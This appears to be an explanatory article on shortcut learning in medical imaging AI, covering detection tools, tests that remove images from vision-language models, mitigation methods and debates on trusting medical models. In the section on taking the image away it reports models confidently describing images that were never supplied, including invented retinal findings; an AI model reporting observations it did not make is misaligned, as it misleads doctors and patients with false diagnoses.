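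A heat map shows where a network found its evidence but doesn't identify that evidence. If the map highlights the lung, the network may have responded to pneumonia or to scanner noise in the same pixels. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) also criticises the usual practice of inspecting maps one image at a time, because it assumes that people can see the misleading cue. A radiologist may recognise a metal marker under a bright patch, but not a subtle sign of sex or race spread over the whole chest. Heat maps are therefore better for checking a suspected visible cue than for discovering an unknown shortcut.

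Their method, OSCAR, replaces visual inspection with a statistical comparison of three networks. For example, to find out whether a network uses sex to detect pleural effusion, a researcher compares:

- the network under test (T)
- a network trained to predict sex (S)
- a baseline network for effusion, trained on data in which effusion is equally common in men and women (B).

A program makes heat maps for all the test images, divides them into regions and ranks the regions by importance for each network. T and S may rank regions similarly just because both look at the chest and ignore the corners. OSCAR allows for this with a partial correlation, which removes the similarity that both share with B:

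*partial correlation = (r(T,S) − r(T,B) × r(S,B)) / √((1 − r(T,B)²) × (1 − r(S,B)²))*

Here r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings. If T and S each have a correlation of 0.8 with B, a correlation of 0.64 between T and S gives a partial correlation of 0, because B explains all their similarity. A correlation of 0.9 between T and S gives a partial correlation of 0.72.

The researchers built a training set from Stanford X-rays of 4,975 women with effusion, 4,975 men without it, and 25 exceptions of each kind (women without effusion and men with it). The partial correlation was about 0.9 for one type of network and 0.8 for another. As they increased the exceptions to 2,000 of each kind, the correlation fell towards zero, and accuracy improved for the worst-performing combination of sex and disease. The performance of a probe for sex hardly changed. For the first type of network, its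 AUC was 0.92 with the biased data and 0.91 with the balanced data.

OSCAR can therefore detect reliance on a cue that people cannot see, but someone still has to suspect that the model uses patients' sex, and the data has to include it. OSCAR also requires a fairly balanced dataset for the baseline, and images aligned well enough that each region contains roughly the same anatomy.

The drop towards zero on nearly balanced data matters because some tests report shortcuts that don't exist. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) ran 12 detection methods on artificial representations that contained no difference between groups. Three methods reported a shortcut every time. On representations of real Stanford X-rays, six to eight of 13 methods reported a shortcut based on sex. Without the three unreliable methods, the count was three to five of ten.

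### Auditing the data before training

Developers can also look for potential shortcuts before they train a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT computes two numbers for every recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph.

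The first, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is based on mutual information:

*utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)*

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The utility is the difference between them. If half the skin lesions in a dataset are malignant, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the presence of a ruler matches the label 75% of the time, H(Y | A) is 0.81 bits and the utility is 0.19 bits. If it matches 63% of the time, the utility falls to 0.05 bits.

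The second number, detectability, measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. An attribute could be detectable only because it is correlated with the disease. If malignant lesions were more common in old people, for example, a network could estimate age by recognising malignancy. To prevent this when the disease affects the image, the audit trains separate age predictors on malignant and benign lesions.

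The table gives the main results for ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's original size carry the highest risk, probably because they reveal the camera or the clinic. Networks could still recover the original size after the researchers resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed both.

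An attribute with a utility of only 0.05 can still harm a network's performance. Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible harm by adding an artificial mark to the images, with about the same utility and perfect detectability. They trained a network on the marked images and tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong label. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, but in Bender and colleagues' photoacoustic study, networks already showed a bias when the device matched the label 62.5% of the time, which also corresponds to a utility of about 0.05 for a two-valued attribute and equal groups.

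In data on 34,386 intensive care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. This fits Agniel and colleagues' finding that the decision to order a test carries information about a patient's prognosis. *Data AUDIT* (2023), a forerunner of G-AUDIT, reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts in image datasets, according to checks against hundreds of trained models.

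The audit shows which attributes a model could exploit, but not which ones it does. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from a sign of disease, because a reliable sign also scores high on both measures. Drenkow and colleagues therefore leave that judgement to subject experts.

The audit also covers only what the dataset records. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, one of G-AUDIT's developers, describes a dataset from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The cancer clinic's pictures often contain rulers, which doctors use to track how tumours grow. If nobody has recorded which pictures contain a ruler, the audit can detect the problem only through a related attribute, such as the clinic.

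### Taking the image away

When a model answers written questions about images, a simple way to test whether a question requires the image is to send it without one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with four leading models of 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six sets of questions, three of them medical. They didn't tell the models that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images, and the medical sets were at the upper end of that range.

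The models often did not point out that the image was missing. In a separate test of 200 questions, models from the same families confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to check a retinal photograph for diabetic retinopathy, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the positions of microaneurysms, haemorrhages and hard exudates, although nobody had attached a photograph. A failed upload could therefore produce a convincing false diagnosis.

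The 70–80% figure makes the questions look easier to answer without images than they are, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the medical sets consists of 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that answers 75% of them correctly with images would keep two thirds of its accuracy by tossing a coin. A fairer measure subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing:

*share kept = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)*

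Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) show the effect of this correction in *The Illusion of Readiness*. They tested GPT-5 and five other models on image questions from the medical journals JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy; chance is 25% for JAMA and 20% for NEJM.

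| Questions | With image | Without image | Share kept, uncorrected | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% | 96% | 94% |
| NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% | 84% | 78% |
| NEJM, image required | 66.3% | 37.7% | 57% | 38% |

The JAMA questions hardly test image reading, because their written case descriptions usually contain enough information to answer them. The last row is more surprising, because GPT-5 did much better than chance on questions that should have been unanswerable without images. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the same test because it often refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want.

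The answer options are part of the explanation. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, exactly chance. The original options must have contained a clue. GPT-5 may have seen the questions during training, or the wrong options may have hinted at the right one. With the image, the same change raised accuracy to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

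In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such clues in 7,706 questions from six medical datasets. Thirteen configurations of openly available models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. The researchers then rewrote some options to remove one clue at a time without changing the right answer. In 306 questions, the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Making the options more similar in length and specificity lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the rewritten wrong options more often and the unchanged wrong ones less often, so the questions had not simply become harder overall.

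A model can learn many such clues. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion weights, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the images. On a held-out test set, it beat the leading models that were given the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percentage points on average. It had practised on questions written in the same way as the test, without learning radiology, so a high score on this benchmark is no evidence of skill at reading X-rays. The random held-out test has the same weakness here as with the green rim, because the clues in the wording of the training questions also appear in the test questions.

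Benchmark designers sometimes look for flawed questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories with this instruction than when they left out the image without comment. Designers who rely on this test may therefore keep questions that a model can answer from the text alone.

A model that can answer a question from the text alone may still use the image when it has one. Wang and colleagues make this point about their own results, and two other experiments support it.

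Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign that it relies on learned associations between images and answers. They acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read. Even so, GPT-5 got about half the changed questions right, while a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and got almost all of them wrong.

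In the second, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each set. With images, the models scored 67% to 73% on what remained of MMMU-Pro, a general academic test, and 39% to 52% on a medical one with five options per question. All three had failed these questions without images, so the images must have helped. On a set about microscopy, the models scored 15% to 23%, about the same as guessing.

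However, the filter can discard good questions. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the filter would remove almost half of a test that had no shortcuts. It also tends to keep questions whose text points to a wrong answer. The 1,000 questions that Wang and colleagues selected and repaired to limit shortcuts may have the same problem, since models scored only 5.2% on them without images, far below chance. Wang and colleagues call the set "shortcut-mitigated" rather than free of shortcuts.

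Researchers can also change the text instead of the image. *Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) gives a model an image and two captions, one with a single medical term replaced at random. Four older specialised models chose the wrong caption more often than expected. A good score would be harder to interpret, because many altered captions make no medical sense, so a model could reject them without looking at the image.

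The effect of removing the image is harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the reasoning may already describe the image. *A Rationale-Conditioned Image-Contrast Audit of OCT Dependence in Vision-Language Models* tests models that predict how patients will respond to an eye treatment. It replaces the retinal scan with a uniform grey image but keeps the model's written reasoning the same. The change in the prediction measures only the direct effect of the scan. If the reasoning already described the scan carefully, the prediction might barely change even though it depended on the scan.

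## How reliance on misleading features can be reduced

When which camera was used predicts the disease in a training set, nothing in that set shows that this relationship will fail elsewhere. Someone has to supply that information, such as a record of each patient's hospital, a second diagnosis, or a second scan of the same tissue.

### Balancing and reweighting

The most direct remedy is to change the training data so that the misleading attribute no longer predicts the label. Zech and colleagues did this when they drew X-rays from two hospitals at the same pneumonia rate. Drawing a balanced sample can mean discarding many patients, so a team may prefer to keep everyone and multiply each patient's loss by a weight:

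*weight = (share of patients from this place) × (share with this label) / (share with both)*

Suppose the eye clinic whose camera leaves a green rim supplies 1,000 photographs, and the village van supplies another 1,000.

| Group | Photographs | Expected number if place and disease were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, diseased | 800 | 450 | 0.56 |
| Clinic, healthy | 200 | 550 | 2.75 |
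| Van, diseased | 100 | 450 | 4.50 |
| Van, healthy | 900 | 550 | 0.61 |

With these weights, 45% of the patients at each place have the disease, so the green rim no longer predicts it. The team only needs to know where each photograph came from and doesn't have to notice the rim, because the weights remove the link between the disease and everything that differs between the two places. They don't help with differences within a place, such as the different scanners used by the two departments at Mount Sinai.

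Weighting makes the results noisier, since 100 diseased patients from the van now count as much as 800 from the clinic. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 900 diseased patients carry about as much information as 356 equally weighted ones. If the van had seen no diseased patients, calculating that group's weight would mean dividing by zero. The early COVID-19 datasets, with cases and controls from separate collections, had this problem. A large network can also memorise the 100 diseased patients from the van, and their loss is then so close to zero that multiplying it by 4.5 changes little.

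Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses the same four groups but adjusts the weights during training. Its objective is

*minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)*

where θ stands for the network's weights, g for a group, n_g for the number of patients in it, and the sum runs over those patients. In practice, the algorithm raises the weight of any group with a high loss and then takes a gradient step on the weighted total. The rule "green rim, so refer" fails badly on diseased patients from the van, so it cannot minimise the largest loss. This is the method that did much better than standard training on the Waterbirds photographs. But a group can also have a high loss because its photographs are blurred or its labels are wrong, and the algorithm will then keep raising its weight although there is no shortcut to remove.

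### Retraining the last layer

Networks usually learn the core feature alongside the shortcut, so changing how the last layer combines them may be enough to reduce reliance on the shortcut. A team trains the network as usual, freezes everything below the last layer, and refits that layer on a smaller set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Only this smaller set needs group labels.

Suppose the network has two final features, h₁ for lesions and h₂ for the green rim, and computes its score as h₁ + 2h₂. On balanced data h₂ is useless, so refitting shrinks its weight towards zero. Now suppose both features mix the two signals:

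*h₁ = lesions + rim*

*h₂ = lesions + 1.1 × rim*

The combination 11h₁ − 10h₂ still cancels the rim exactly, but it multiplies any independent random noise in the two features by about 15, so the refitted classifier would perform poorly. This kind of overlap may explain why Le and colleagues had limited success with medical images. Refitting also fails if the network never learned the core feature, for instance because the correlation was perfect or because the X-rays were shrunk until the fractures were no longer visible.

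Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, learned features from a different diagnosis so that they could retrain the last layer without balanced data for the diagnosis of interest. They studied 1,296 patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. In the training set for heart failure, everyone with the condition was 63 or older and everyone without it was younger, but in the test set age and heart failure were unrelated.

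A network trained directly on the skewed heart failure data reached an AUC of 0.66. Jabbour and colleagues trained another network on two large public collections of chest X-rays, then to detect pneumonia in their own patients, using data in which pneumonia was unrelated to age. They froze its features and fitted only the last layer, with its 1,024 inputs, to the skewed data, and this network reached an AUC of 0.84. With 111 test patients, both figures are imprecise (the 95% intervals are 0.54–0.77 and 0.73–0.92), but the pattern was the same for sex, body mass index, race and pacemakers.

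The last layer was trained only on the skewed data, so it would have used age if age had been easy to detect from the features. The method therefore depends on the first diagnosis being free of the same bias. To test this, the researchers blurred X-rays by different amounts so that the blur predicted heart failure, and then made it predict pneumonia too. A weak correlation with pneumonia did little harm. When the correlation was strong and the blur was fairly easy to detect, the method's advantage over ordinary training almost disappeared.

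This remedy needs no record of the heart failure patients' ages, which is useful if a hospital receives a trained network without its training data. But it does need a clinician to judge that the two diagnoses share visible signs, such as fluid in the lungs, and someone to find cases of the first diagnosis without the bias. The large public collections were only a partial substitute because nearly all of their 14 labels were also correlated with age.

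### Separating and erasing attribute information

Another group of methods changes the representation itself. Disentanglement splits it into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and adds a penalty when the two parts carry overlapping information:

*loss = classification loss + strength × dependence(z₁, z₂)*

Distance correlation and mutual information both measure the dependence between the two parts of a representation, z₁ and z₂. Distance correlation checks whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂, and it is zero only if the two parts are independent. G-AUDIT uses mutual information to compare attributes with labels. Adversarial training keeps the representation undivided. It trains a classifier to recognise the confounder from the representation, while training the representation to make that classifier fail.

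Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared these methods on Stanford chest X-rays. They selected training images so that the patient's sex matched the label for pleural effusion 95% of the time. They tested the networks on images without this correlation and on images with it reversed. The last column of the table shows how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier could recover the patient's sex from the part of the representation meant for the disease; 50% is chance level.

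| Method | AUC, no correlation | AUC, correlation reversed | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing the data by repeating images from the rare groups gave almost all of the benefit. The more elaborate methods removed more information about sex but hardly improved the diagnosis. They helped more on retinal scans where the confounder was an artificial filter. When the correlation was reversed, the AUC on those scans was 0.74 with ordinary training, 0.90 with rebalancing, and 0.98 with rebalancing and distance correlation.

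All of these methods need a label for the confounder on every training image. The networks' representations also had only four numbers, two for each part, and separating a representation with hundreds of numbers may be harder.

Pathologists more often start from a foundation model that has already been trained. Zhang and Luber (2025), in *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, kept such models frozen and trained a small network, called an adapter, on top. The adapter's output goes to two classifiers, one that predicts the disease and one that predicts the hospital. The algorithm reverses the sign of the hospital classifier's gradient before it reaches the adapter, so each update that would have made the hospital easier to recognise makes it harder.

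A 2025 study tested a method for reducing hospital bias in 11 models, using 4,029 patches of two kinds of breast cancer from four hospitals. With the method, the UNI model's AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while its AUC for the type of cancer fell from 0.982 to 0.961. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes the method as maintaining or improving disease classification. That is roughly true of accuracy in the 2025 results, but the disease AUC fell slightly for nine of the 11 models.

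The hospital figure may also overstate how much information the adapter removed. UNI's accuracy at predicting the hospital fell to 22%, below the 30% of patches that would be correct if the prediction were always the largest hospital. A classifier can score below this baseline because training has pushed it towards wrong answers, so a new classifier trained on the same features might recover more information about the hospital.

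Other methods adjust each hospital's features separately, without training an adapter. The simplest, mean-centring, subtracts a hospital's average representation from that of each of its slides. On stomach tissue, *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) reports that mean-centring cut the accuracy of recognising the hospital from 91% to 71%, compared with 52% for always guessing the largest hospital. Corrections that also adjusted how features vary together brought this accuracy below 60%, but gave slightly worse results on the medical task. Some of the remaining hospital information was apparently harmless.

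Centring can also remove signs of disease. Suppose a feature is 1 for cancer and 0 for healthy tissue, and that 80% of the slides from hospital A show cancer, compared with 10% from hospital B. The averages are 0.8 and 0.1, and they differ only because the hospitals had different patients. After centring, a cancer slide from A has the value 0.2, which is closer to a healthy slide from B (−0.1) than to a cancer slide from B (0.9).

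This may partly explain why such corrections have mixed effects. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested ComBat, which adjusts each centre's average and spread. In one set-up with the model CONCH, the robustness score rose by 2.1 points on lymph nodes and fell by 4.0 on breast cancers. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (2026) reports more consistent gains (3% to 11%) from a method that aligns features of labelled data from one hospital with those of unlabelled data from another. But its standard experiments used equal numbers of each class from both hospitals. A team can arrange this only if it already knows the diagnoses at the new hospital, or at least how common they are.

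### The same tissue under different stains and scanners

Researchers can avoid differences between patients by comparing images of the same tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, which adapts existing pathology models in this way. It uses a public dataset with 46 types of human tissue, stained with 13 protocols and scanned on seven machines. The resulting 91 slide images are aligned, so a given location in every image shows the same piece of tissue or the next thin slice of it.

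Each training step uses patches from the same 900 locations under two combinations of stain and scanner. The algorithm compares the representation of a patch from the first combination with those of all 900 patches from the second. The contrastive loss is low if the patch from the same location is clearly the most similar, and high if others are about as similar. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so neither helps identify the match, and the network can lower the loss only by representing the tissue. Training adjusts a set of added weights less than 5% as large as the original network.

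SPECTRA raised the robustness index for all seven models, including from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2. The index is higher when patches resemble others of the same tissue class rather than others from the same hospital. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the same index was used to decide when to stop training. Better evidence comes from 38 separate classification tasks, where the average AUC rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038.

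However, calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match how often the predictions are right, worsened for four of the seven models, including Virchow2. This would matter to a doctor who acts on a stated risk, and a developer who checked only the AUC would miss it.

Accuracy also fell on one set of tasks from TCGA, a large public collection of cancer slides, in 20 of 21 comparisons and by 5 points on average. In TCGA, each code for a sample's source stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model can partly identify the cancer from features specific to the institution. The adapted models may have lost this shortcut, or they may have lost useful biological information. SPECTRA's developers say their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

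The fine-tuning in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* improved the index by a similar amount, and the gains carried over to new hospitals. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features for lymph-node patches formed clusters that partly matched the hospital but did not match the presence of cancer at all. Afterwards the reverse was true, although none of the five hospitals had supplied data for fine-tuning. The paper does not disclose its training objective or data, so other groups cannot repeat the procedure.

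SPECTRA needs no diagnoses or hospital labels, but laboratory staff must prepare the same tissue in many ways, and someone must decide that stain and scanner should make no difference. Neighbouring slices don't contain exactly the same cells, so training may also teach the model to ignore small but real differences. Matched slides also don't remove confounders that come from the patients, such as the overlap between BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability.

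### What somebody still has to know

SmartEye's programmers had to describe what a haemorrhage looks like, whereas a team that reweights its data only has to know that the place of examination should not affect the grade. This knowledge is much easier to supply than a formula, and it covers marks that nobody has noticed. But it is still domain knowledge, and a team can lack it or get it wrong.

A dataset may not record even a well-known confounder, such as the chest drain. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) used one that does, a collection of 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand on which experts had outlined both the pneumothoraces and the tubes.

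Some methods try to do without such labels by assuming that networks learn spurious features first. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly, treats the examples it gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcut, and then trains a second network with extra weight on those examples. Qiu and colleagues show that this can fail completely, because networks can learn core and spurious features at the same time. In the retinal example, a network might learn to detect large haemorrhages as early as it learns to detect the green rim. It would then grade a van patient with large haemorrhages correctly, and the method would not count that patient as an exception. Almost all these methods also rely on a balanced validation set to choose their settings, so someone still has to label the attribute.

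Reliance on an attribute is harder to reduce when the attribute can mislead a model but also carries real clinical information. Glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, becomes more common with age, and both ageing and glaucoma change how the optic disc looks. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) removed the directions for age and sex from the features of six foundation models. Disease predictions got worse in all 12 combinations of model and task, by up to 0.09 in AUC. Either the models had used age and sex to guess who was ill, or removing them had also removed signs of disease.

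To test whether the losses came from using age and sex as predictors or from overlap between the features for age and disease, Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person of similar age and, where there was enough data, the same sex, then repeated the removal on the pairs. If the features overlapped, removal should still have lowered performance. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest the test could reliably detect. The original losses therefore came from using age and sex as predictors.

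Sharma calls this a shortcut. The term is fair for the dataset with the largest losses, because its healthy volunteers were younger than its patients, which exaggerates the link between age and glaucoma. But in an ordinary clinic, older patients are at higher risk, so a model that ignores age lacks useful information.

One solution is to remove the attribute from the image model and add it back in an explicit step. The weights in the retinal example made the disease equally common at both places. Suppose a model trained with them gives a photograph a 50% chance of disease. In reality, 80% of clinic patients and 10% of van patients have the disease, so if it looks the same at both places, the true figure is 83% for a clinic patient and 12% for a van patient. A doctor can make this correction by multiplying the odds, and update it when the mix of patients changes. However, the correction counts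 the place twice if the model still uses it, and removal is often incomplete. In Sharma's experiments, linear erasure hid age from simple classifiers, but a small neural network could still predict it from the features. Fine-tuning one model on the small glaucoma dataset nearly doubled how closely its scores followed age in healthy eyes, without changing its AUC.

### Whether larger and more varied data is enough

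Identifying confounders would be unnecessary if scale alone solved the problem, and there is some evidence that scale helps. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* credits larger and more diverse training data with making recent models more robust to differences in scanners and stains, even without a mechanism designed for that purpose. In brain imaging, *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training* reports that carefully tuned models for Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism had no statistically detectable differences in AUC between subgroups, although 87% of the people in the autism data were male. This evidence is limited because a test can miss real differences when subgroups are small, and equal AUCs don't rule out a shortcut that works equally well in every subgroup.

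The evidence that scale alone is not enough is stronger. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* found that models trained on millions to billions of images still carried distinct hospital signatures. These signatures could cause misclassifications, and standardising the stain colours did not remove them. All 20 models in the PathoROB benchmark had the same weakness. Even when *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* trained classifiers on data from several hospitals at once, explicitly aligning the features improved results by about 6%.

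Both sets of results make sense if the benefit of added data depends on how it varies. Data from a thousand more hospitals would weaken the link between a disease and any one scanner, but not the link between a collapsed lung and a chest drain, which is much the same everywhere. To weaken that link, somebody has to know that the drain is a problem and look for X-rays taken before treatment.

No remedy is reliably the best. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images and found no consistent ranking of the methods, whether they changed the weights, the features, the loss or the data. Only ten studies reported on calibration or uncertainty, so regressions like SPECTRA's could be common but unnoticed.

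## What would justify trust in a medical model

Nobody can show that a neural network has no shortcuts, because each test can detect only particular kinds. Hospitals still have to decide which models to use. Some philosophers and computer scientists would base that decision on tested performance, some on whether people can follow the model's calculation, and others on how its makers built and checked it.

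### Performance without an explanation

Researchers used to expect expert systems, programs that reasoned from specialists' knowledge, to justify their advice from causal knowledge of the subject. The philosopher London replies in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine itself often fails to meet this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. Careful testing justified these treatments, and London thinks it can also justify a model, provided the tests cover the specific task.

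Medical models differ from drugs in two ways that weaken the comparison. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital and acts on bodies that work in much the same way, but a model's input also depends on the local scanners and on what doctors have already done to the patient. Results from one hospital are therefore a weaker guide to how the model will perform at another. Most tests of diagnostic models also measure agreement with labels, while drug trials usually measure how patients fare.

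London can accept both points and ask for better tests, and the well-known failure of the Epic Sepsis Model supports this position. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and more than half of US hospitals deployed it. According to Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, attribute this largely to training data that relied on billing codes instead of clinical signs of when sepsis begins. Independent tests exposed the failure without anyone explaining the model's predictions, and the problem was that so many hospitals had adopted it anyway.

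### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that hospitals and courts should use interpretable models, whose form is restricted so that people can follow them, such as a short list of rules. The alternative is to explain a black box with a second, simpler model. A simpler model that matched the black box perfectly would make it unnecessary, but if the two match only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which.

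An explanation model can match every prediction of the original model and still misrepresent how the original made them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A second model could reproduce many of its predictions from race alone. Its explanation would then be that someone is high-risk because they are Black, although the original never used race.

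*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the best medical example, a US project of the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs.

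A less accurate system with readable rules learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. But a model that used the rule to decide admissions might have sent these patients home.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't see what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead, where they could fix the asthma problem by changing one weight.

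Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and fitted a model of the form

*risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …*

Training determines the shape of every *f* and *g*, but each *f* depends on one input and each *g* on two, so a doctor can inspect them all as graphs. The age curve, for example, rises from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to 0.35 for those over 85. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, that difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests (large collections of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

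The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Risk also appeared lower when a kidney test was missing, which suggests doctors did not order it for patients who looked healthy.

People had chosen all 46 inputs, and even the chest X-ray entered the model as named findings such as "pleural effusion", so the bias came from how hospitals had treated their patients, not from feature learning. Choosing the inputs by hand did not prevent the error but made it easy to see.

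An expert who sees the problem in the asthma graph can flatten the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but can't tell from the data how large the increase should be, since few of these patients went without intensive care. Whether the graph needs repair depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) notes in a talk that the original model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know how patients will do under the usual care.

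Rudin denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. The evidence is strongest for tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains on images, where interpretability is also harder to define. But she thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

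Images remain the hard case because pixels aren't named features. A network could be designed to justify each diagnosis by matching part of an X-ray to a stored example. A radiologist could then check which parts matched, but might not notice that they matched because of scanner noise. Readable models reveal the mistakes that a knowledgeable reader can recognise, as in the asthma example.

### Explanations of single predictions

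Many developers offer an explanation with each prediction, usually a heat map. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that such explanations should not reassure a doctor about an individual patient. The doctor still has to guess what the model found in the highlighted region, and people tend to assume it found what they would have looked for.

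Rudin gives an example in which the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog. Developers who show only the map for the correct label hide this similarity.

Heat maps can still reveal visible faults, such as a model's reliance on a metal marker in the image. Ghassemi and colleagues accept such methods for auditing models across many cases, but argue that trust should be based on thorough validation.

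### A reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply reliabilism to medical algorithms. This is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People trust a thermometer on this basis without knowing how it works. Evidence that a medical algorithm is reliable includes checks of the software, tests of how it behaves when conditions vary, its record in earlier use and the expert knowledge that went into it. They add that a reliable output does not settle what a doctor ought to do for a patient.

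Trust in a medical model requires more than a good test score, because it depends on a reliable process, including how developers chose the data and what they did when something went wrong. That reliability holds only under particular conditions, which somebody has to specify. A model that detects chest drains could have an excellent record on hospital wards and still fail on untreated patients in the emergency department. The sepsis model also shows that wide use doesn't establish a good record unless someone has measured the results.

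### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best evidence from clinical use comes from mammography. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI. The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

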